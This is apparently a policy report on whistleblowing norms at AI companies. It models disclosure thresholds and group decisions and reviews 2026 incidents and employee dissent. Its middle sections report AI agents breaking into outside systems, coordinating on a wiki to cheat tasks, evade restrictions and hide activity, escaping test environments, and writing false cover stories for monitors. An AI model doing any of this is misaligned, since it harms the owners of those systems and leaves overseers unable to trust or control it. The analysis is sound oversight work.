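If only one employee knows, there is no curse to correct. With a threshold of zero, she is equally likely to make either error, and any private cost makes her decisions worse on average. With a threshold of 2, she misses 84% of warranted disclosures, twice the share that a group of five misses.

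The best threshold rises with the size of the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if V follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The thresholds are almost exactly the same if V is either −1 or +1, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the distribution assumed for V.

For forty independent judges, the best threshold is about 2.2. Without any private cost, a harmful disclosure would be almost certain. With a threshold of 2, the group would disclose in about 5% of cases where disclosure is harmful and fail to disclose in 0.1% of cases where it is warranted. The same private cost that keeps a lone evaluator from disclosing is therefore about right when a whole department knows the secret.

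A company's most sensitive information usually reaches few people. If three people saw the results of a safety test, the unilateralist's curse is weak and even a moderate private cost causes a lot of error. The curse is a stronger reason for restraint when hundreds of employees can open a document, though many such documents will be less important.

Some disclosures need several people to cooperate. One employee may have the test results, another the internal emails about them, and a third may know what the board heard. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this reverse of the curse, in which any member of a group can block a plan by refusing to take part, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. If all three employees have to agree, they miss 40% of warranted disclosures even with no private cost, and 88% with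 a threshold of 1.

### When graver secrets cost more to disclose

A fixed private cost causes fewer missed disclosures when the stakes are higher. With a threshold of 2, five people miss 42% of disclosures with a value of +1, but 0.01% of those with a value of +3. If this were realistic, employees would keep quiet about minor problems but speak up about disasters, and underdisclosure would be a much smaller worry.

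But the private cost may rise with the seriousness of the secret. A company has more to lose from the news that it misreported a dangerous test than from a complaint about slow paperwork, so it has more reason to punish the employee who disclosed it. Its shares would also fall further, and any employee who owns some would lose more money. If the threshold always stays 1 above the true value, the group misses 42% of warranted disclosures, no matter how valuable they are.

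An employee can sometimes make a harmful disclosure at little risk to herself. For example, she might post a jailbreak that works on every company's models, believing that publicity will get it fixed. This would help attackers, but her employer might hardly mind, because the post would embarrass its competitors just as much.

Suppose the threshold is 2 for a warranted disclosure and 0.5 for a harmful one. The group of five then misses 42% of warranted disclosures and makes 29% of harmful ones. If the threshold were 1.25 for both, which is the average of the two, those rates would fall to 8% and 6%. Private costs that are reasonable on average can therefore still cause many errors when they deter warranted disclosures more than harmful ones.

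If the private costs are reversed, with a threshold of 0.5 for warranted disclosures and 2 for harmful ones, both error rates fall below 1%. Nobody can arrange this perfectly, because that would require knowing in advance which disclosures are warranted. But a company or a legislature can partly achieve it by treating different kinds of disclosure differently. Reporting confidentially to a regulator is less likely to do harm than posting a model's design online, so it makes sense for reporting to carry a lower private cost.

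The evidence is mixed on whether retaliation is worse for more serious secrets. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* used data from military and civilian employees of a large US base. Among women, retaliation was associated with serious wrongdoing, wrongdoing that affected the whistleblower directly, and a lack of support from others. Among men, it was associated with a lack of support and with having little power, but the study doesn't list serious wrongdoing as a factor for them.

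*Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants that focused on financial fraud, found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and the retaliation people experienced. Type is not exactly the same as seriousness, though the accountants did regard some types as more serious than others. Both studies also leave out people who stayed quiet because of the heaviest threats, which could make the relationship look weaker than it is.

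### Waiting for someone else to speak

So far, each employee has decided without considering what her colleagues might do. In practice, she may hope that one of them will speak first and spare her the consequences. Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) as a game in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts gives something up. He linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of people to hold back in an emergency when others could help, which Darley and Latané had described in 1968.

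In the game, everyone gets a benefit b if somebody acts, and anyone who acts bears a cost c, which is smaller than b, so a person who is alone always acts. With more people, the best outcome is for exactly one of them to act, but if they can't talk to each other, they have no way to choose who. The usual solution is for everyone to act with the same probability, set so that each person is indifferent between acting and waiting.

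Acting gives her b − c for certain, while waiting gives her b only if at least one of the others acts. The expected payoffs are equal when the chance that none of the others acts is c/b. If each person holds back with probability q, that chance is q^(N−1), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody acts is then q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the cost is half the benefit, a person alone always acts. Two people each hold back half the time, so the chance that neither acts is 25%. With five people, each holds back 84% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 42%. As the group grows, this chance approaches 50%.

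More witnesses make silence more likely. If a larger group were more reliable, each member could safely leave disclosure to the others, and would do so until the group was no longer reliable. However many witnesses there are, each will be willing to disclose only if there is still a 50% chance that none of the others will.

All five people in this game know that the disclosure is warranted, and each would make it if she were the only one who knew. In the earlier model, a cost of half the benefit means a threshold of 0.5 for a disclosure with a value of +1. If five people ignored each other in that model, all of them would fail to disclose only 0.3% of the time.

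The two models can be combined. If an employee thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will disclose, her own disclosure makes a difference only 40% of the time, so she must think it 2.5 times as valuable to justify the private cost. This raises a threshold of 0.8 to 2. If she has no private cost, her threshold stays at zero whatever she expects others to do. Private costs are therefore more harmful when employees think someone else may disclose.

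### Do more witnesses help in practice?

Experiments support the prediction that individuals hold back more in larger groups, but they don't always support the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have nobody act. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, asked students at the University of Mannheim to play versions of the game for small amounts of money. When the cost of acting was half the benefit for everyone, 39% held back in groups of two and 72% in groups of five, compared with predictions of 50% and 84%. If they chose independently, nobody would have acted in about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, a much smaller increase than the predicted one from 25% to 42%.

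Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested a range of group sizes. People again volunteered less in larger groups, but groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Allowing for some randomness in people's choices could explain this. Some participants were also much more willing to volunteer than others.

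*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reviews several experiments with similar results, including one in which somebody always volunteered in groups of more than nine. Guha explains this by arguing that some people plan for the worst and always volunteer because they assume nobody else will. A large group is likely to contain at least one such person. The curse works in much the same way, because the least typical member of a large group again decides what happens.

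*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment closer to whistleblowing. One player proposed how to share a pot of money whose size only some of the others knew. These insiders could reveal the size to the rest. They had a selfish reason to do so if the pot was small, because the others might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. If the pot was large, an insider could only have unselfish reasons to reveal it.

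When only one insider could speak, close to 60% did so, whether the pot was large or small. When a second insider could also speak, the share who spoke fell to 20% for large pots but did not fall for small ones. If the two insiders chose independently, the chance that at least one revealed a large pot would be 36%, so adding a second insider made disclosure of large pots less likely.

These results may not conflict. A lone witness can be certain that the problem will stay hidden if she stays silent. A second witness removes that certainty, and the theory predicts a big drop in disclosure. As more people join, it becomes more likely that one of them will speak regardless of what the others do. If so, secrets that two or three people know are the least likely to come out, because each person can leave it to the others but the group may be too small to include someone who always speaks. But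 these results come from games with small stakes, and a person who always volunteers when it costs a few dollars may not do so when it could end her career.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that employees make independent errors, but colleagues who read the same report and talk to the same people will tend to make the same mistakes. If all their errors were identical, five employees would judge no better or worse than one. More realistically, half of the variation in their errors might be shared, which would weaken the curse but make private costs more harmful. The chance of a harmful disclosure with no private cost would fall from 58% to 41%, while the chance of missing a warranted disclosure with a threshold of 2 would rise from 42% to 59%.

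The same assumption makes the figures for forty people look much too good, because if all forty trust the same misleading summary, they do not provide forty separate chances to notice the problem.

Employees can also learn from each other's silence, which the model leaves out. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking a disclosure is equally likely to be warranted or harmful, then learns that four colleagues saw the same evidence and said nothing. If they had nothing to lose by speaking, their silence is about 790 times as likely if the disclosure is harmful as if it is warranted, so she should be almost certain that it is harmful. If they all had a threshold of 2, their silence is only twice as likely if it is harmful, so she should still give it about a one in three chance of being warranted.

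Even this assumes that her colleagues have finished deciding. Weesie (1994) points out in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when people can see what others do, they must decide how long to wait in the hope that somebody else goes first, while the delay itself does harm. Four silent colleagues may all think the disclosure is warranted and be waiting for the evaluator to go first.

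Finally, some employees have less to lose than others. When one player in Diekmann's two-player games would lose 10 points by acting and the other 50, for a benefit of 100, the player with less to lose held back only 5% of the time and the other 81%. Most pairs apparently understood without talking that the player with less to lose should act. But in groups of five where one player would lose 40 points and everybody else 50, the player with less to lose held back more often than the others (70% against 44%). An employee with only slightly less to lose than her colleagues may not realise that they are counting on her.

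A single employee with nothing to lose can greatly change how often a group discloses. If four people have a threshold of 2 and the fifth has a threshold of zero, the group misses only 8% of warranted disclosures instead of 42%, though it makes 16% of harmful ones. But an employee with a grudge may have a threshold below zero because she wants to hurt the company. If hers is −1, the group makes half of all harmful disclosures, and raising the private cost for the other four would not stop her.

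## Is silence the larger error at AI companies today?

In the threshold model, either silence or mistaken disclosure can be the more common error, depending on what a person stands to lose by speaking and how many people know. Which is more common at real AI companies is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Most of it is news reporting from 2026, much of it about OpenAI. The public learned late about several incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, but it also heard a lot of open criticism from people who build them.

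### Incidents that came out late

Koch argues that companies left to police themselves share only what they want to, and cites four incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or misused other people's computer systems. The underlying news reports describe four rather different cases.

| | Who found it | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face break-in** | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | 20 July, by its own account | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
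| **German wiki** | Independent researchers, in late August | Weeks before the news broke, according to two unnamed people | 4 September |
| **Australian Medicare portal** | OpenAI | By 12 August | Late September |
| **US government websites** | OpenAI; an outside lab found more | Not public | 25 September |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company timeline summarised in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was not concealing its role in the meantime. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. It made the connection only on 20 July, when it contacted the company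 about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. If the timeline is right, OpenAI went public a day after it found out.

The wiki case looks worse for OpenAI. Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says agents began using a German wiki for programmers as a message board in May. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, two researchers outside the company, found this while searching the internet for stray agents.

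Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from others, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. That would be direct evidence of suppressed disclosure, but the Reuters text in Geo News doesn't mention such pressure. OpenAI said afterwards that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

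Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released to Australia's parliament, reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI found the breach itself. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating first. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

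The American incidents were milder. MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own review found agents reading public information on Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites. Transluce, an independent research lab, found what appeared to be a crude, unsuccessful attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack a Department of Education site.

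That week Altman said OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Koch and a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) apply the remark to disclosing incidents, but the news site Axios applies it to the company's review of its agents. Only the first reading would make it an admission that OpenAI had held back what it knew.

Only the wiki case clearly fits the charge that OpenAI kept an incident quiet until outsiders found it, and Koch claims only that this happened at least once.

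### What employees could have disclosed

When a company delays, its employees have disclosed too little only if at least one of them knew about the problem and going outside the chain of command at that time would have been worth the harm.

Nobody at OpenAI could have disclosed the Hugging Face attack before the company recognised it, but two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. There is no sign that anyone took this warning to a regulator or an outside evaluator before the attack. A confidential report might have led someone to ask about monitoring while there was still time to improve it, and would have given attackers little useful information. This may be the most harmful silence of the four cases, although the warning's importance is clearer now than it was then.

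Some employees also knew about the wiki. Besides the investigators, Von Arx and Byrd noticed repeated visits to the site by OpenAI staff. Disclosure would have done little harm, because the agents' messages were already on the open web. The moderator would have learned who was filling the site with junk, and other companies could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same. So the employees probably disclosed too little, though their silence may have lasted only a few weeks. People eventually talked to Reuters, but it is unclear whether they would have if outsiders had not found the wiki first.

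Whether silence was a mistake in the Medicare case depends on whom an employee would have told. Telling a newspaper in August would have publicized a security hole in a government server while it was still open. If the employee had privately warned the agency instead, it would have had four more weeks to close the hole. But anyone who knew about the breach could reasonably have expected the company to send that warning itself any day. The agency might also have been slow to act on an earlier email, since it took almost 36 hours to notice the one OpenAI sent, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days.

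OpenAI's exit agreements, which stayed secret for about five years, are better evidence of employee silence than any of these incidents. But OpenAI dropped the terms in 2024, so the episode shows how long strong pressure can keep employees quiet and is weaker evidence of how much they are hiding now.

The 2026 incidents are also an unusual sample, because agents left traces on other people's computers. Von Arx and Byrd could find the wiki edits with a browser, but they could not have found a misreported safety test that way. The public most needs employees to disclose problems that stay inside a company, because outsiders are least likely to discover them.

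### Estimating what nobody reports

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's earlier work on whistleblowers covered only frauds that came to light. Their later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimates how many did not, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. When Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at the old accounts. Investors and journalists were suspicious of these companies too. An existing fraud was therefore more likely to come out at a former Andersen client than at another company.

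Suppose the same share f of ordinary companies and former Andersen clients commit fraud. If a fraud's chance of exposure is d at ordinary companies and s at former Andersen clients, then fraud is exposed at f × d of ordinary companies and f × s of former Andersen clients. Dividing the first share by the second removes f, which nobody knows, and leaves d/s. Since s can't be more than 1, d can't be more than d/s. For example, if fraud came to light at 3% of ordinary companies and 9% of former Andersen clients, then at most a third of frauds normally come to light.

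The actual result was also about a third. Dyck and colleagues estimate that around 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7–14%. The true share that stays hidden could be higher, because even suspicious auditors miss things. It could be lower if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, though Dyck and colleagues argue they weren't.

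No such estimate exists for AI companies. Like Andersen's collapse, the Hugging Face attack prompted people to look for more cases, and they quickly found some. OpenAI reviewed its past runs, and several competitors made similar disclosures in the following weeks. But Andersen's clients came under suspicion because of their auditor, whereas OpenAI came under suspicion because of its own agents, so it may have had more to find than its rivals. There is also no good comparison group, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and most of them started looking at about the same time. Nobody has settled which kinds of AI misbehaviour a company ought to report either, whereas fraud has a legal definition.

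Comparing two independent searches might give a better estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose OpenAI's review found 40 incidents on public websites and Transluce found 20, with 5 on both lists. Transluce would have found an eighth of OpenAI's 40. If it also found about an eighth of all incidents, its 20 would imply a total of about 160. The true number would probably be higher, because the most conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists. Neither organisation has published the complete list this would require.

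Even a good count of hidden incidents would not measure underdisclosure, because nobody at the company will have noticed some of them, and others will have been too minor to be worth reporting outside it. To estimate underdisclosure, a researcher would also have to find out who knew about each incident, and when.

### The open dissent of 2026

Many AI employees openly criticised their employers in 2026, which suggests that fear does not keep most of them quiet. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within a week. More than 1,000 people signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July.

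Elite researchers also seem to have changed what their companies do. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published by Axios, that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped move the company from opposing regulation towards supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology.

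On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted a seven-part thread accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within two days 100 million people had seen his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be deciding this alone.

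Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

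Two Axios reports relied on unnamed sources. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of models taking steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

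### Opinions or nonpublic facts?

Most of this dissent consists of opinions. Coxon's thread usefully told the public how alarmed an insider was, but it gave regulators no particular test or incident to ask about. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan was more informative, since few people are better placed to know. But Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed with Coxon in public, so Hubinger was hardly defying the company.

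The September report contained more new information. Its sources gave a rough number of incidents, described the kinds of behaviour involved, such as escaping from test environments and trying to avoid monitoring, and said that many of the incidents were not yet public. The number may be less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies. Anthropic itself had just published that one model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments it could not complete any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

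In November, sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If true, this is an important nonpublic fact, and a regulator could ask to see the tests. But the report omits which models did this, how often, and in what tests, so neither outside experts nor the companies could easily confirm or rebut the claim. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and it is unclear how many sources had seen the results themselves.

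The evaluator in our example knows something quite different, that her company published a misleading summary of a particular test. Employees in 2026 spoke fairly freely about their general fears, but there are far fewer public examples of an employee revealing a specific failure that the company was hiding.

### Were the dissenters too valuable to punish?

Some of them probably were. The best researchers are scarce, and Curi reports that pay packages for a few have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. They often have favourable vesting schedules and a lot of freedom to post what they like. If OpenAI dismissed one of them for criticising its lobbying, a rival would hire that person, and other researchers might follow.

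Other dissenters had different kinds of protection. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were numerous, the sources for the Axios reports were anonymous, and Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had less reason to fear for his career there. According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), he left two months before his stock options would have vested. He would have lost those options by resigning even if he had said nothing, so losing them is better evidence of how much he wanted to leave than of what he sacrificed by speaking.

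The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October were well known in their field, which suggests that professional standing doesn't protect everyone. If the company's account is right, it dismissed them for how they handled specific information, not for their opinions. Other employees may have concluded that they can say AI might kill everyone as long as they don't discuss particular test results with outsiders.

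Open dissent is therefore good evidence that AI employees can express opinions, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, but weak evidence that they can disclose specific facts, because the people who can speak most safely may not be the ones who know about a failure.

### Blake Lemoine and other mistaken claims

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told The Washington Post that LaMDA, an unreleased company chatbot he had been testing, was sentient. He had already taken the claim to Google's executives, who rejected it. He then published an edited transcript of conversations with LaMDA. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him the following month.

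Few experts found the transcript persuasive. LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human writing to produce plausible replies, so it could talk about having feelings whether or not it had any. The evidence did not support Lemoine's confidence, though nobody can prove that LaMDA had no feelings.

His case closely fits the unilateralist's curse. Google said hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of no one else who had made such claims.

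It is harder to say what harm he did. Google had published a paper on LaMDA's design months earlier, so the transcript gave competitors little, and within a year the company had publicly released a chatbot based on LaMDA. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, argued that talk of sentience distracted people from the harm such systems were already doing. He may also have made it more embarrassing to raise serious questions about AI consciousness. But many people first learned from him how convincingly a chatbot could imitate a person, several months before ChatGPT came out. He was probably wrong, but it is debatable whether his disclosure did more harm than good, and so whether it was mistaken in this report's sense.

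Another doubtful claim emerged in November 2023, when Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which they feared could threaten humanity. A source told The Verge the board had never received such a letter. Q* seems to have led to the reasoning models that OpenAI released the following year, which caused no catastrophe. After the Hugging Face attack, though, one could argue that the researchers were early rather than wrong. The leak led to a few weeks of excited speculation but no obvious damage.

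There seems to be no well-documented case in which a good-faith disclosure by an AI company employee seriously harmed the public. This is some evidence that such cases are rare, because companies have a strong reason to publicise them. It is much weaker evidence that leaks of technical secrets rarely cause harm, because a foreign government that copied a training method from a leaked document would not announce it, and the company might never find out.

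### Which error dominates for which information

For opinions about risk, neither saying too little nor saying too much looks like a very large error. Many millions of people have heard from insiders that AI may be catastrophic, so one more such statement adds little. If an opinion is wrong, others can answer it, as they answered Lemoine. Silence may be a bigger problem at companies whose staff have spoken up less, or where contracts forbid criticism, as at Google DeepMind in London. The public would also learn more from hearing what a typical employee thinks than from hearing the boldest ones again.

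For specific safety failures, silence is probably the larger error. Someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki, and someone knew about the poor monitoring, but outsiders had to find the wiki and an attack exposed the monitoring. Suppose that two serious failures at AI companies stay hidden for each one that becomes public, as with corporate frauds, and that employees know about half of the hidden ones. There would then be one missing disclosure for every public failure. To do as much total harm, mistaken disclosures would have to be as common as public failures, or individually much worse than missing disclosures. The public record contains far fewer mistaken disclosures than that.

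The fraud figures may not apply to AI companies, which have also started to reveal more themselves. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour by its models and a framework for disclosing such cases, and Anthropic asked an outside organisation to examine its models. If this continues, employees will have fewer failures left to reveal, though companies are least likely to volunteer the most embarrassing ones.

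For technical secrets, such as working jailbreaks, unpatched vulnerabilities and the designs of unreleased models, mistaken disclosure is probably more dangerous than silence. A single leak can irreversibly give attackers or competitors useful information, and the public rarely needs the details. The personal risks that keep employees quiet about these secrets may do some good.

Many disclosures mix a safety failure with a technical secret. Whoever told The Information about Astra's "looping" design revealed that the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor and part of the reason why. The public had a strong interest in the first fact and competitors in the second. OpenAI acknowledged in its own paper that the model was harder to monitor, which didn't require anyone to leak the design.

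## What norms should AI company employees adopt?

If employees disclose too few specific safety failures, companies and lawmakers can make disclosure less risky for them, for example by protecting them from dismissal. Campaigners and colleagues can also urge employees to be braver and speak on weaker evidence. Both approaches lower the threshold for disclosure, but they tend to affect different people.

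In the threshold model, the group with four employees at a threshold of 2 and one at zero misses 8% of warranted disclosures and makes 16% of harmful ones. If a new law halves what the four would lose, their threshold falls to 1. The group then misses 1% of warranted disclosures and makes 23% of harmful ones.

Now suppose a campaign urges employees to speak on weaker evidence, but there is no new law. The four still have as much to lose, so they ignore the campaign. The fifth follows its advice, and her threshold falls to −1. The group again misses only 1% of warranted disclosures, but it now makes 50% of harmful ones.

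A law that protects whistleblowers does better than a campaign that urges employees to speak out, because it frees people who had kept quiet out of fear. Whether they speak then depends more on what they think of the disclosure itself. The campaign mostly moves people who were ready to speak anyway, and it leaves them to face the consequences. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and most of them suffered retaliation. More appeals to conscience would probably lead more people to speak out and suffer the same treatment.

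The unilateralist's curse remains even when employees have less to lose by disclosing. They still need some way to avoid harmful disclosures, especially when many people know the secret.

### Deferring to the group

Under the principle of conformity, anyone who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. An employee who follows it can keep her opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

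The group could decide by majority vote. If it can't hold a vote, each member could choose to act only if she thinks a majority would approve. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, would avoid the unilateralist's curse, because one person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

Groups have sometimes adopted shared norms. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines that most of them accepted. But they could debate the question openly because the research was not secret.

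The result of a vote at an AI company depends on whether employees can vote without fear. Suppose five employees vote on a disclosure by secret ballot, at no personal risk, and σ is 1 as before. The majority approves 3% of harmful disclosures and rejects 3% of warranted ones. If they vote by a show of hands instead, and raising a hand is as risky as disclosing, each might have a threshold of 2. The majority then rejects 97% of warranted disclosures.

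An employee who stays silent because her colleagues do is relying on something like that show of hands. She could defer to an existing institution instead, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that the institution may be biased. At an AI company that institution is usually the management, which may have approved the misleading summary.

They suggest that Daniel Ellsberg's leak might pass the test if the imagined vote included outsiders as well as officials with access to the Pentagon Papers. The evaluator could likewise ask how potential victims of a cyberattack would vote if they had seen her test. But they haven't seen it, so her answer would mostly reflect her own opinion.

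Deference makes more sense for technical secrets. In the late 1970s *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, when probably only four governments knew. Its staff thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. When a disclosure could do that much irreversible harm and many people could make it, an employee should defer even if some of her colleagues are silent from fear. If three people, including her, know that a safety test was misreported, she should give weight to what the other two tell her in confidence and very little to their public silence.

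### Presuming in favour of some reports

Employees could instead report a concern in confidence to someone outside the chain of command whenever it is grave, specific and checkable, unless they have a good reason not to. A concern is grave if many people could be badly hurt, specific if it identifies a particular test, model or decision, and checkable if the recipient could find out whether it is true. A concern that the published summary lists the model as failing a task that it passed in the test log would qualify, but "Our safeguards are terrible" is too vague.

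This resembles the "substantial and specific" danger in New York's law. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read it as requiring the prospect of a catastrophe.

Under this presumption, employees would speak before they are certain, but a false alarm does much less harm when the recipient can check the concern. Suppose a false alarm would waste $200,000 of staff time at the agency and the company, while a true report would prevent $50 million of damage. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance that the concern is real exceeds about 0.4%. Employees shouldn't report every hunch that passes this test, because an agency that received thousands of them would stop checking carefully. Requiring a specific, checkable claim keeps the number down.

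When an employee publishes material, nobody can check it first or take it back, so the presumption in favor of reporting should cover only confidential reports. She should also leave out technical details that the recipient doesn't need.

This norm would prevent more underdisclosure than a norm of deference would, probably without causing many more mistaken disclosures. But the law protects only some reports of dangers that break no law, so a company might still be free to dismiss an employee for following the norm. If the norm were widely shared, it could at least make colleagues less likely to see such a report as a betrayal, because they would expect it.

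### Consulting before acting

Two or three colleagues who compare their estimates of a disclosure's value can do much better than any of them alone. Suppose three people each make an estimate and disclose if the average is above zero. If their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, compared with 1 for a single estimate. A disclosure with a value of −1 or +1 is then 1.73 standard deviations from zero, and the group gets it wrong 4% of the time.

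| Three employees know | Harmful disclosure happens | Warranted disclosure doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Each acts alone, no private cost** | 40% | 0.4% |
| **They average and decide once, no private cost** | 4% | 4% |
| **The same, but half the variation in their errors is shared** | 11% | 11% |
| **Each acts alone, threshold of 2** | 0.4% | 60% |
| **They average and decide once, threshold of 2** | Almost never | 96% |

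They have to decide only once. If someone who loses the argument goes ahead anyway, the curse returns.

Consulting also makes underdisclosure worse if everyone is still afraid. When the three employees each act alone with a threshold of 2, one of them will sometimes overestimate the value of a warranted disclosure enough to make it despite the personal risk. Averaging their estimates makes such errors rarer, so the group misses 96% of warranted disclosures instead of 60%. Colleagues who consult should therefore settle whether the disclosure would be good for the public before they discuss who would make it and what they would risk.

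Shared culture weakens the benefit. Colleagues at an AI company have read the same internal documents, own the same equity and mostly chose to work there because they liked its approach. If half the variation in their errors is shared, the error rate is 11% for three people, and even a hundred people could not get it much below 8%. Colleagues can preserve the independence they have by writing down their estimates before they talk, but including somebody with a different background and no shares in the company would help more.

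Confidentiality rules make that difficult. Telling an outsider about the test may breach her NDA, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing the information may itself be the disputed step. She can usually talk to others who already have access, but if the company restricts access tightly, there may be only one or two, and one of them may have written the summary.

A lawyer is the easiest outsider for an employee to consult, since professional privilege generally keeps the conversation confidential. But a lawyer can't tell her whether she has misread a test log. Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report. If its staff included technical experts, the office could help with both legal and technical questions.

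### Information escrow

An employee may not know whom she can safely consult. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose a way for people to find out whether others share a concern without revealing themselves first. Their main example is sexual harassment. Victims are often willing to support a complaint but not to make the first one, because the first person to complain faces the accused alone and may not be sure that what happened to her was serious enough to report.

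An escrow for AI employees would work like this:

1. An employee writes a report and gives it to a trusted intermediary outside the company.
2. The intermediary keeps it confidential and does nothing with it.
3. Someone else deposits a report about the same problem, without knowing about the first.
4. The intermediary sends both reports to an agreed recipient at the same time.

If two employees report the same problem at the same time, neither has to go first, and the company can't dismiss the matter as one person's grudge. The reports are also more credible if the two haven't discussed the problem, because neither could have copied the other.

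A report that finds no match stays in escrow, and Ayres and Unkovic call such reports "orphaned". They accept that an escrow could reduce the total number of complaints if it attracts people who would otherwise have complained openly, so they would let depositors go ahead without a match at any time. They expect escrows to be most useful when people currently report too little and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

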